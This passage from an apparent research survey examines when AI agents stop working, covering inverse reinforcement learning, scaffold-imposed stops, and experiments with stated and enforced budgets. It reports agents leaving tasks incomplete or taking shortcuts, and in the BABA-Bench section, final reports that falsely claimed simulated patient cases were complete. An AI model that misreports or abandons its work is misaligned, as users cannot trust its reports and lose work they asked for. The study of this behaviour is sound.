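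An agent that misjudges its progress gives a misleading picture of its standards. Suppose the satisficer believes that τ is 10 when it is 20. It will stop after 16 calls, believing that quality has reached 0.8 when it is only 0.55. An observer who knows the true curve would wrongly conclude that the agent's standard is 0.55 rather than 0.8. Better checking would make the agent work longer.

An agent's own explanation is also poor evidence of whether it really weighs costs, because explanations can closely follow an assigned role. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted 13,780 of the reasons that agents wrote just before taking the early point. Agents told to act as children mostly wrote about impulse or craving (54 per cent), while those told to act as older people mostly wrote about costs and benefits (64 per cent).

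### Working back from behavior to goals

The cost-weigher always stops at a quality of 1 − cτ/k, so in any single condition it behaves exactly like a satisficer with that threshold. The two behave differently only when k, c or τ changes. The same problem arises more generally in inverse reinforcement learning, which is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time.

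Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked when behavior determines the reward. They studied entropy-regularized agents, which usually choose good actions but keep some randomness. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here V(s) is the total value of state s, and Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a there plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. A larger λ makes the agent more random.

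Their first theorem says that observing one agent in one environment is never enough, even if we know its behavior, its discount factor and its λ perfectly. Pick any values v(s) for the states. Then the reward

f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ × (expected v of the next state) + v(s)

produces exactly the observed behavior. There is one free number for every state, so infinitely many rewards fit.

Very different rewards can produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent that already has an answer stops half the time and searches again half the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and stopping leads to a final state with value 0. This behavior fits a reward of −0.62 for each search and 0 for stopping. It also fits a reward of 0 for each search and 6.24 for stopping, in which case delay matters only because it postpones the reward for stopping. We might call the agent averse to effort under the first reward and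 eager to finish under the second.

A second discount factor distinguishes the two agents. At γ = 0.5, the effort-averse one would stop 59 per cent of the time and the eager one 96 per cent. More generally, Cao and colleagues' second theorem shows that we can recover a reward up to a constant if we observe an agent acting on it under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The constant makes no difference because the agent receives it whatever it does. Two environments are sufficiently different if no change to the values of the states, other than adding a constant, leaves behavior the same in both. In practice they must also differ by a good margin, or small errors in measuring behavior become large errors in the recovered reward. We can recover less from agents without the added randomness, because an agent that always takes its best action doesn't reveal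 how much better that action is than the others.

If agents' discount factors are unknown, finding only one reward that fits their behavior doesn't show that the reward is correct. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied several agents that share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They showed that an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factors may find no reward that fits, or exactly one that fits but is wrong. In a toy problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors they tried on a fine grid had a unique reward that reproduced the behavior, but about 40 per cent of these rewards led to large errors on new tasks. More variety among the agents helped, and in each of the three problems they tried with three agents, only the true discount factors had a reward that fit.

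If an experimenter has only a few runs of an agent, the planning horizon that best fits them may be short even though the agent plans far ahead. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) inferred rewards from limited demonstrations and found that assuming a shorter horizon than the real one often reproduced the demonstrator's behavior better. A long horizon allows many more possible strategies, so a small sample can mislead the analyst more easily.

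These theorems apply only partly to language models. They assume an agent that pursues one fixed reward, and nobody has shown that a language model does. A model does choose its words with definite probabilities, but the first theorem shows that a reward can be found to fit any behavior that gives every action some chance. Being able to describe a model as maximizing a reward is therefore no evidence that it does. Experimenters also can't set a model's discount factor. A prompt can ask the model to care less about later results, but we don't know what discount factor, if any, that request produces, so we are in the position that Yao and colleagues describe.

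Changing the environment, for example by moving τ from 20 to 40, is more practical. But the reward has to stay the same in both environments, so creating the new one by rewriting the prompt is risky, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that system prompts shift most models' propensities. Changing what the tools return is safer. The theorems also explain why loose caps reveal so little. A hidden cap has no effect on an agent that stops before reaching it, so an agent that stops before 50 is in the same environment whether the cap is 50 or 500.

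### Recording choices before they are final

Economists have a similar difficulty with people. A shopper who buys the third of forty phones may have stopped there because it was good enough, or may have looked at all forty and liked it best. The final choice can't separate these cases, so Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, worked out what we could infer if we also saw how a person's provisional choice changed during the search.

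Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, collected such data from students at New York University. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a sum, with three or seven additions and subtractions. Most amounts were small and a few were large, averaging about $4. With no time limit, students failed to choose the largest amount 38 per cent of the time.

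In the main version, 76 students could change their selection at any time for up to two minutes. The computer paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards, so they had a reason to always keep the best option found so far selected. Their clicks show which option they had selected when they kept searching and when they stopped.

To estimate a threshold from these records, Caplin and colleagues assumed that a student holding an option worth v stops with probability Φ(v − h), where h is the threshold in dollars and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A student whose option is worth exactly h stops half the time, and one whose option is worth a dollar more stops 84 per cent of the time. To handle censoring, the researchers counted a student as having stopped only if the student pressed the submit button while a better option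 was still on the screen. A student who simply made no more changes might have run out of time or might already have held the best option.

The thresholds for simple sums were $9.54, $11.18 and $15.54 with 10, 20 and 40 options. For complex sums they were lower, at $6.36, $9.95 and $10.84. A fixed threshold correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78 per cent with complex ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time, the human counterpart of the 32-call habit, fit poorly. Students who found a good option straight away stopped early, and those who changed their selection the most took much longer.

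But a maximizer can use a threshold as well, as the house seller did. Caplin and colleagues worked out the best strategy for a person who finds each attempt to evaluate an option costly, and with no time pressure it is even a fixed threshold, like a satisficer's. The person should stop once the expected gain from evaluating one more option no longer covers the cost:

expected value of (next option − h), counting only options better than h = κ/p

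Here κ is the cost of an attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. For amounts distributed like these, the left side is close to 4 × exp(−h/4). If κ/p is 33 cents, the best threshold is about $10, which is in the range the students used.

Caplin and colleagues tried to tell the two explanations apart by looking at how the threshold changed. It fell when the sums became harder, as it should if people weigh the effort of searching. But it rose with the number of options, although the best threshold doesn't depend on that number. Because the payment moment was random, further search became less likely to affect the payment as the two minutes ran down, so the best threshold fell over time. The researchers found no sign that students lowered theirs. They suggest that people may use a threshold as a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings, as Simon proposed.

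They also ran what amounts to a budget experiment. Adding a two-minute limit to the untimed version raised the average rate of missing the best option from 33.7 to 39.5 per cent across the six combinations of screen size and difficulty. This shows that the limit mattered, but not how. Some students may have run out of time, and others may have settled for less from the start because they knew about the limit.

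Agents are easier to study this way than students, because their logs list every page they open, in order. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions for such records. A satisficer should choose the last option it examined, unless it examined them all, and it should be less likely to keep searching when its best option so far is more valuable. The first prediction fits shopping better than research, where an answer often combines several pages. The second applies to both, but testing it requires knowing how good the agent's answer is at each step. An experimenter can find out by copying the run at each step and asking the copy for its answer, which leaves the original run undisturbed.

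Real agents may not match any column of the table exactly. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between products and found that the rule they used to stop searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing. An agent might also combine the two, for example by going from 32 calls to 38 when the stakes double, where a pure cost-weigher would go to 46.

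## Did the agent stop, or was it stopped?

To estimate when an agent would stop by itself, an experimenter has to know which runs the agent ended and which the cap ended. Experimenters get this from the scaffold's log, which is less reliable than it looks. Some scaffolds cut a run off and log it as finished. Others show the model text that makes it wrap up early, and the log then correctly records that the agent ended the run, even though the text caused it to.

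*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures: one selects what the model reads, one carries out the model's actions, and one decides when the run is over. Caps and time limits belong to the procedure that ends the run. System prompts and cuts to tool results belong to the other two, which affect what the model writes next but don't end the run.

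| What the scaffold does | What a full log shows | How it could pass for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the run at a turn cap or time limit | The model's last message requests a tool, and no answer follows | In a chart of run lengths, the agent never goes past 30 turns |
| Cuts off a reply at an output-length limit | The last message breaks off in the middle | The scaffold finds no complete tool call and accepts the fragment as the answer |
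| Ends the run at any reply without a tool call | The last message announces more work, asks a question or refuses the task | The recorded reason is "finished" |
| Ends the run at the first use of a submit tool | A submit call with budget left, and no chance to revise | The agent seems content with a poor result |
| Shortens a tool's result | A notice of the cut, then conclusions based only on the visible part | The agent does a small part of the task and stops |
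| Kills a slow command | An error from the tool, then an easier attempt or none | The agent seems to give up easily |
| Replaces old messages with a summary, or runs out of context | A summary that leaves out part of the instructions, or a rejected request | The agent does less than the user asked |
| Asks for brevity in the system prompt | A normal finish, with the cause visible only in the full prompt | Short runs look like the model's own habit |

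### Runs that the scaffold ends

Limits on turns and time vary widely. *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, in several agent programs and kept each program's own limits. One program, nanobot, stopped after 30 iterations or 300 seconds. Agent-Zero allowed 1,200 seconds, so the same model could work up to four times as long at a stretch.

A scaffold rule that ends the run after any reply without a tool call is harder to notice. *VAST* (2026), which tests agents on attacking simulated computer systems, uses this rule and records the ending as "model_finished". A model that refuses the task on safety grounds also replies without a tool call, so it gets the same label as a model that has finished. If the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can read at once, the run ends with no recorded stop value.

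Weaker models also sometimes announce a step without taking it. An agent might write "Next I'll look up the third bridge" but not request the search, and this rule would then end the run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that a scaffold's builder has to make, including whether to prompt such a model to continue, for instance up to three times. Such prompts create the opposite problem for an experimenter, because some of the agent's apparent persistence then comes from the scaffold.

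A submit tool can end a run too early if the scaffold accepts its first use without checking. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested small models with and without a completion gate, a safeguard for models that can't recognize that their work is incomplete. Switching the gate off raised the number of runs that produced nothing from zero to three for a model with 1.9 billion parameters, but did not change it for a model with 0.75 billion. These counts are low, but the small models typically failed by exiting normally with an empty working directory, which would not appear in a log of crashes.

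### Stops that the scaffold brings about

Cognition makes Devin, a programming agent. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the company reported that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end. The model behaved normally once Cognition turned on a window of one million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000. Before that change, such a run would have looked like an ordinary self-stop in the log. A setting in the scaffold determined whether this tendency in the model's weights appeared.

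Many scaffolds free up space in the context window by replacing old messages with a summary. Joshi found that one does this when the window is half full and another at 85 per cent, and warns that free-form summaries drop constraints. If a summary reduced the request for all sixty bridge dates to "the main bridges", the agent might find a dozen dates and stop because it thought the task was finished. Anthropic's developer guide advises telling Claude if the scaffold will summarize, because otherwise Claude may try to wrap up its work as it nears the window's limit.

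Slow commands raise a similar problem. The scaffold mini-swe-agent kills any command after 30 seconds. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) set the limit at 1,800 seconds, mentioned it in the tool's description, and returned a recognizable error code when a command was killed. An agent whose ten-minute test is repeatedly killed after 30 seconds has a reason to skip the test. If the agent knows why the test was killed, it can try to split it into shorter commands.

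Prompts and default settings can also make a model look lazier without any change to its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about worse answers to three changes in its products. On March 4, Claude Code's default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium. From March 26, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic later tested the effect of individual prompt lines by removing them, and one evaluation showed that this line caused a 3 per cent drop. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

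These changes could explain some of the laziness that Laurenzo saw in Claude Code, though Anthropic's account doesn't show how much. Such causes are also hard to find from behavior alone. Anthropic had access to the weights, the prompts and the logs, yet it had tested the brevity line for weeks without noticing any harm.

### Recording why each run ended

Joshi proposes that every run should end with exactly one recorded reason, and that any end other than a normal finish should appear on the screen. Even Joshi's own scaffold, Crewroom, failed the checklist item on how a run ends, along with 13 of the other 29 items. When a connection closed before the model signalled the end of its reply, Crewroom displayed and stored the partial reply as a complete one.

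*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for controlling robots, records whether the agent ended each episode itself or hit a limit. Three models each did 900 episodes, with limits of 150 decisions and a fixed amount of simulated time. Gemini-4-Argon ended 829 episodes itself and used about 33 decisions on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 112 but hit one of the limits in 380 episodes, so its average understates how long it would have continued. GPT-6 Astra averaged 80 and hit a limit in 104 episodes. For each model, the log also separately lists episodes that ended with a completion flag set by the environment, which an experimenter might otherwise count as the agent's own decisions to stop.

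The reason a run stopped also has to be recorded separately from its score. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) cancelled programming runs after 20 minutes and graded whatever code was there. Of 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution. Counting every cut-off run as a failure, or every correct run as one the agent ended itself, would have misclassified those 22.

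### The same model in different scaffolds

Arjmandi mainly wanted to compare scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same 80 tasks twice in Anthropic's scaffold and twice in deepagents, which works with models from many companies. The success rates were nearly equal, at 48.8 and 50.0 per cent. But the time limit ended one of 160 runs in Anthropic's scaffold and 32 of 160 in deepagents, where the median number of tool calls was twice as high (90.5 against 44.5). With GPT-5.5, the limit ended no runs in OpenAI's scaffold and seven in deepagents. So Opus 4.8 would seem much more persistent to an experimenter who tested it only in deepagents than to one who used only Anthropic's scaffold.

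In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. They sorted failures by type and argued that the pattern comes from the scaffold, since it was similar for both models. In OpenHands, they classed only three failures with Qwen 3.6 Plus and one with MiniMax M2.5 as stopping when stuck. The other two scaffolds, Goose and OpenCode, had between 15 and 20 such failures for each model. OpenHands was also the only scaffold in which agents accepted plausible but wrong solutions, six times with Qwen and eight with MiniMax.

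The scaffold alone doesn't explain their data, though. Goose's 40-turn cap accounted for one failure with Qwen and eight with MiniMax, so the model also mattered. OpenCode had no turn cap, so none of its runs failed that way.

Some working habits stay with a model when its scaffold changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. GLM-5.3 spent 30 to 58 per cent of its time on testing and building in every scaffold, whereas Inkling spent 42 to 51 per cent on reading and searching. In a typical pairing of model and scaffold, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of giving up early.

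The reverse comparison, with many models in one scaffold, also shows large differences. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models act as advocates for simulated patients, for example by arranging for an insurer to pay for a walker. All had the same tools and a stated limit of 150 actions. Of 1,053 runs that left required work undone, the agent ended 744 with the "finish" tool, and 219 reached the limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 46 steps on average, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the limit. Inkling used all 150 actions in more than half of its runs.

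The scaffold and the limit were the same, so these differences must come largely from the models and their reasoning settings. But they could reflect different abilities to judge progress rather than different standards. Reviewers found 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome.

The share of self-stops also depends on how tight the limit is for the tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has much longer tasks and a 90-minute limit. Time ran out in 79 per cent of its unresolved runs, and the agent stopped early in only 19 per cent. The difference between this and the 71 per cent of self-stops in *BABA-Bench* therefore does not show that agents are more persistent at computer work than at work involving patients.

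### Who stops Claude Code?

Companies that sell agents can observe far more runs than a benchmark contains. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used 500,000 Claude Code sessions to compare how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops increased faster with complexity than user interruptions did. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

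Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work between a user's message and the next stop. The most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent)
- to request missing credentials or access (12 per cent)
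- to get approval before acting (11 per cent)

Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent). They also interrupted because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent).

Few of Claude's reasons for stopping look like a decision that it has done enough. An agent without a password can't continue, and an agent that asks which of two designs the user prefers will usually go back to work after the reply. Pausing rather than guessing is still a kind of restraint, and Anthropic trains for it by reinforcing Claude's choice to pause in ambiguous situations. So the weights plausibly contribute to the pattern.

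The usage data can't show how much. Users choose the tasks, and complex requests may leave more unspecified, which would lead even an agent with a fixed threshold for asking to ask more often. Users also change with experience. Those with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent and were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step.

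Claude Code's design also affects when Claude pauses. By default, the user must approve each action, and in Plan Mode Claude presents a plan for approval before starting. Anthropic acknowledges that features like Plan Mode might affect how often Claude asks. Measuring that effect would require giving Claude the same tasks with the feature on and off.

Run lengths in the study have the same ambiguity. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could work independently for longer than they do. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements could all have contributed.

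### What happened when the cap came off

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested directly how much a cap had cost the agents. They used three jobs, each too large for a model to do item by item within its budget:

- MAVE: extract a given attribute, such as the material, from product listings (4.77 million items)
- ESCI: judge how well a product matches a shopper's search (2.62 million items)
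- RAID: judge whether a language model wrote a document (5.62 million items)

The agent had to build something that needed little compute, such as a program or a small trained model, and use it to answer every item. Ten models did each job twice in the same scaffold, for 60 runs in total. Each run had a budget of ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input tokens counting a tenth. Agents were told in the prompt that the run would end when either budget ran out. They could check their remaining budget at any time and could end the run themselves with a tool for marking the task complete.

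For comparison, each model also answered 1,000 items from each job zero-shot, meaning one at a time and without tools or examples. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent scored below the 95 per cent confidence interval for its model's zero-shot score.

Agents ended 39 runs voluntarily, and the token cap ended the other 21. At least 27 of the 48 low scores therefore came from runs that agents ended themselves, even if all 21 capped runs scored low.

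One of the voluntary stops was a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the ESCI file with a reading tool that shows at most 50 kilobytes at a time. The tool returned lines 1 to 49 with a notice explaining how to see more. The agent ignored the notice, treated those 49 items as the whole job, answered them and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens, about 99 per cent of its budget, left. We can't infer its standard for "enough" from this, because it stopped on a miscount that a bigger budget would not have prevented.

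A run by Claude Sonnet 5 is harder to interpret. The agent applied a small ready-made model to all of MAVE without training it for the task, and stopped after spending 1 million of its 5 million tokens. It scored 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Sonnet 5's zero-shot score was 0.444. The agent may have been content with a rough answer, or it may have thought the result was good, since it had no answer key.

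The 21 capped runs were mostly failures of planning. Eight of them ended without the required output file, including four by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, that agent noted that it should watch its budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through paid calls to its own model, and soon used up the budget.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 runs with the budget still stated but no longer enforced. Substituting the new runs for the originals reduced the number of runs below the zero-shot interval only from 48 to 47, but some scores improved much more. Claude Opus 5's average on RAID rose from 0.713 to 0.929, above its zero-shot score. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.184 to 0.386 on MAVE and from 0.500 to 0.800 on RAID, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ESCI it gained only 0.074 and remained at about half its zero-shot score.

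The count of 47 understates the cap's effect, because a run can improve a lot and still fall short of the interval. The individual gains may overstate that effect. Opus 5's original average on RAID is consistent with one good run at about 0.93 and one that delivered nothing, which scores 0.5. If that is what happened, most of the improvement came from replacing a single failed run, and a second attempt under the same cap might also have succeeded. Sonthalia and colleagues didn't repeat the 21 runs with the cap in place to check.

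The rerun removed only the enforced limit. The agents still read that they had 5 million tokens and could still see how many were left, so their behavior may not show how long they would have worked if nobody had mentioned a budget.

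## Does telling the agent its limit change its behaviour?

A budget in the prompt can affect an agent from its first step, while a hidden cap can't affect it until the run reaches the cap. Suppose the agent with the bridge question reads "You have 50 searches". It now knows how many searches it has, so it can plan to check the third date in another source. It may also infer how many it is expected to use, since someone who allows 50 searches probably thinks the question is hard or wants thorough work. An agent that would have stopped after six searches might continue for that reason.

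*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) warns that a model may fill in details that a prompt leaves out, and that these details can change with the treatment. Changing "20 searches" to "50 searches" may therefore also change how big the agent thinks the task is. If the agent then works longer, it may have learned that the limit allowed more work, or it may have taken the number as a request to run that many searches.

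### Stating and enforcing a budget separately

An experimenter can state a budget or not, and enforce it or not, which makes four conditions. Many evaluations both state and enforce the budget, so a change in the results could come from either. In the tool-using part of *R³-Bench* (2026), for instance, the scaffold shows agents how many actions they have left and blocks further counted actions when the budget runs out. In their rerun, Sonthalia and colleagues still stated the budget but did not enforce it.

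With all four conditions, three comparisons are informative:

- Enforced only, against no budget: what the cutoff costs.
- Stated only, against no budget: what the words do when no run is cut short.
- Stated and enforced, against enforced only: whether knowing about a real limit helps the agent work within it.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran all four conditions on 136 short programs, each with a bug to fix. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model wrote a corrected program at each turn and received only the number of tests the program passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. A fifth condition enforced the cap but replaced the budget sentence with a neutral one of similar length, which described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs.

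| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Stated only | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced only | 53.5% | 630 |
| Enforced, with neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 |

The cutoff lowered the success rate by 20 points. With the cutoff in place, the rate was 4.4 points higher with the budget stated than with no added sentence, and 7.2 points higher with the neutral sentence used in the fifth condition. Compared with the neutral sentence, stating the budget changed the success rate by −2.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.2 to 0.7). The neutral sentence may not be entirely neutral, since it mentions evaluations, and the researchers tried only one wording. Still, an experimenter who compares a budget sentence with no sentence at all can easily credit the budget with an effect that other text would also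 have had.

The stated-only condition bears most directly on restraint, and there the stated budget barely limited this model's token use. The agent was told it had 1,532 tokens, but its runs used about six times as many on average. In 121 of the 544 runs, it ran until it hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 runs when the prompt didn't mention a budget.

However, the set-up gave the agent little chance to show restraint. It could give up only by replying three times without any code, and a cap of two attempts left it almost nothing to plan. Nabi and colleagues suggest that stating a budget might matter more in large repositories, where agents use much of it exploring, or when the budget counts something an agent can track, such as turns.

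### Google's running budget display

In November 2025, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that stated budgets mattered much more. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. The agent had separate, equal caps on searches and pages opened. The standard version was not told how much of either budget remained.

| Cap per tool | Budget display | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers |
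|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% |

Raising the search cap from 30 to 100 added only half a search per question. The agent reached the cap of 30 on 9 per cent of questions and the cap of 50 on 0.8 per cent. It never reached the cap of 100, stopping by itself with about 86 searches left on average. The rise in accuracy from 10.5 to 12.6 per cent may come partly from the 9 per cent of runs that the lower cap had cut off, and partly from chance, since the higher figure has a margin of 1.2 points either way.

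Liu and colleagues then added a running display that showed the agent, after every tool result, how much of each budget it had used and how much was left. With the display, accuracy was 12.8 per cent at a cap of 10 and kept rising with the cap, to 14.6 per cent at 100. At a cap of 100, Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 1.8 points higher with the display than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1 point higher.

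The researchers conclude that standard agents lack "budget awareness". They say the agent without the display follows a rigid strategy and stops when it thinks it has a good enough answer or is stuck, unaware that it has resources left.

The flat search counts only weakly support this, because raising a hidden cap that an agent rarely reaches makes little difference, whatever its reason for stopping. The agent was unaware of its budget only because nobody had told it.

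The gains from the display are better evidence, but the display came with instructions. Each status message ended with "Make the best use of the available resources." The opening prompt also contained rules for four levels of remaining budget:

- 70 per cent or more: send three to five varied queries at a time, open up to two or three pages, and explore broadly.
- 30 to 70 per cent: send two or three precise queries and open one or two pages.
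- 10 to 30 per cent: send one focused query and open at most one page, to check a single fact or finish the answer.
- Below 10 per cent: avoid the depleted tool unless one last call is essential.

These rules make search effort depend on the cap. An agent that follows them leaves the top level after one or two batches of queries under a cap of 10, but can send between seven and eleven batches first under a cap of 100. The rules also recommend opening pages at nearly every level, which could explain why the agent with the display opened more of them. Liu and colleagues take the extra reading as a sign that the agent allocates its budget more deliberately, but it could have been following the rules.

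The agent's information and instructions therefore changed together. A missing condition would show the agent the same running numbers without the rules or the closing line. If accuracy still rose with the cap, the information would be enough. If the numbers alone made no difference, the gains would depend on the instructions. Another condition could keep the advice to search broadly and then narrow down, but leave out all the numbers. If that worked as well as the full display, the agent would have needed better search advice rather than a budget.

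### Ramp's ignored counter

A test by Ramp, which sells spending controls to businesses, comes close to the bare display. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a budget of 50,000 tokens. A live counter in the prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that the run would stop and fail if the agent exceeded the budget.

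Ramp found no meaningful change in success rates, average spending or the number of turns. In over 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, which also had no visible effect. Finally, Ramp added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns. However, an agent far below its limit has no reason to ask for more, and Ramp doesn't report how many of those turns came near the limit.

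Next, Ramp made the agent choose at the limit between continuing with a bigger budget and ending its work. In one version, the agent called a function to continue by default and had to add the word "deny" to stop. It continued 97 per cent of the time. When the prompt listed the two choices neutrally, it continued 79 per cent of the time. Ramp's presentation of the choice made that 18-point difference, so we should be careful about reading either figure as the model's own willingness to go on. Even at the lower rate, the agent showed little restraint, but stopping meant failing a task it had been told to finish. Ramp points out that the agent had no real incentive to stop.

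Ramp concludes that spending controls belong outside the agent. This may be right, but Ramp sells that kind of control. It also published no figures for the comparisons in which nothing changed, so we can't tell how small an effect it could have detected.

### Why the display worked and the counter didn't

The kind of task doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also tried their display on SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent, the scaffold Ramp used. With a cap of 50 tool calls, the display raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's success rate from 36.8 to 55.4 per cent. The agent used almost the same number of calls, 46.0 without the display and 45.7 with it.

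An average so close to 50 means the cap must have cut off many runs. The most likely reason for the gain is that agents with the display submitted their work in time. With a looser cap of 70, the gain shrank to 7 points, which fits this explanation. So a stated budget doesn't always lead an agent to do more. It can also increase self-stops by helping the agent finish before the budget runs out.

The experiments still differ in at least three ways. Ramp's agent saw a number and a warning, whereas Google's agents also had rules for what to do at each level. A single line of instruction may not be enough. When Nabi and colleagues added "Plan your work and stay within this budget", their agent did no better, but it had only two attempts to plan.

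Google also counted tool calls, while Ramp counted tokens. An agent can predict that its next search will use one call, but it can't predict how many tokens its next attempt to fix a bug will use, even with a counter showing how many are left.

The models also differed, and training strongly affects whether a model responds to a stated budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every turn and measured how much they spent when the budget wasn't enforced. Before further training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training that rewarded only task success did little to fix this, and the model then spent about the same amount whatever budget it was told.

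The researchers also trained the models with rewards that depended on the budget. In the simplest successful version, a run that overspent received no reward, even if it solved the task. The larger model's use of steps and tokens then generally rose and fell with the stated budget. It also made more tool calls per step when steps were scarce, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The trained models still stayed within budget more often than the untrained ones on budgets they had not trained on and on a new benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. Tool-call budgets were a partial exception, because the number of calls depended much more on the task's difficulty than on the stated budget.

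Ramp similarly suggests that its own results arise because models get no training reward for frugality. This is a guess, since Ramp doesn't know how GPT-5.4 was trained, but Lamb and colleagues' results make it plausible. Testing both models with each of Google's full text and Ramp's bare counter, with the budget in the same unit, would show how much of the difference comes from the text and how much from the model.

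### Predicting what the rest of the task will cost

To use a stated budget well, an agent has to predict how much more work the task needs. In June 2026, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues) tested this ability on GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software problems and managing a simulated warehouse.

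The models first did each task without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed the log up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. It could give a range or answer that the task could no longer succeed within the budget. Because the researchers asked afterwards, the estimates didn't add to what the run used, but the study didn't test how agents estimate while they work.

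The estimates were poor. In successful runs on the software problems, the range contained what the model still needed 44 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The best result on any task was 50 per cent, for Gemini on the warehouse task. On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget.

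If agents usually underestimate how much budget a task needs, they should rarely stop early because they expect the remaining budget to fall short. They could still stop early because they misjudge how much is left, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Cognition's programming agent. Showing an agent its remaining budget can correct that mistake, but not a wrong estimate of what the task needs.

Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run when the model first called the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, even though these warnings came late. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The models' warnings therefore contained useful information about their chances of success, but the models didn't act on it without being told to.

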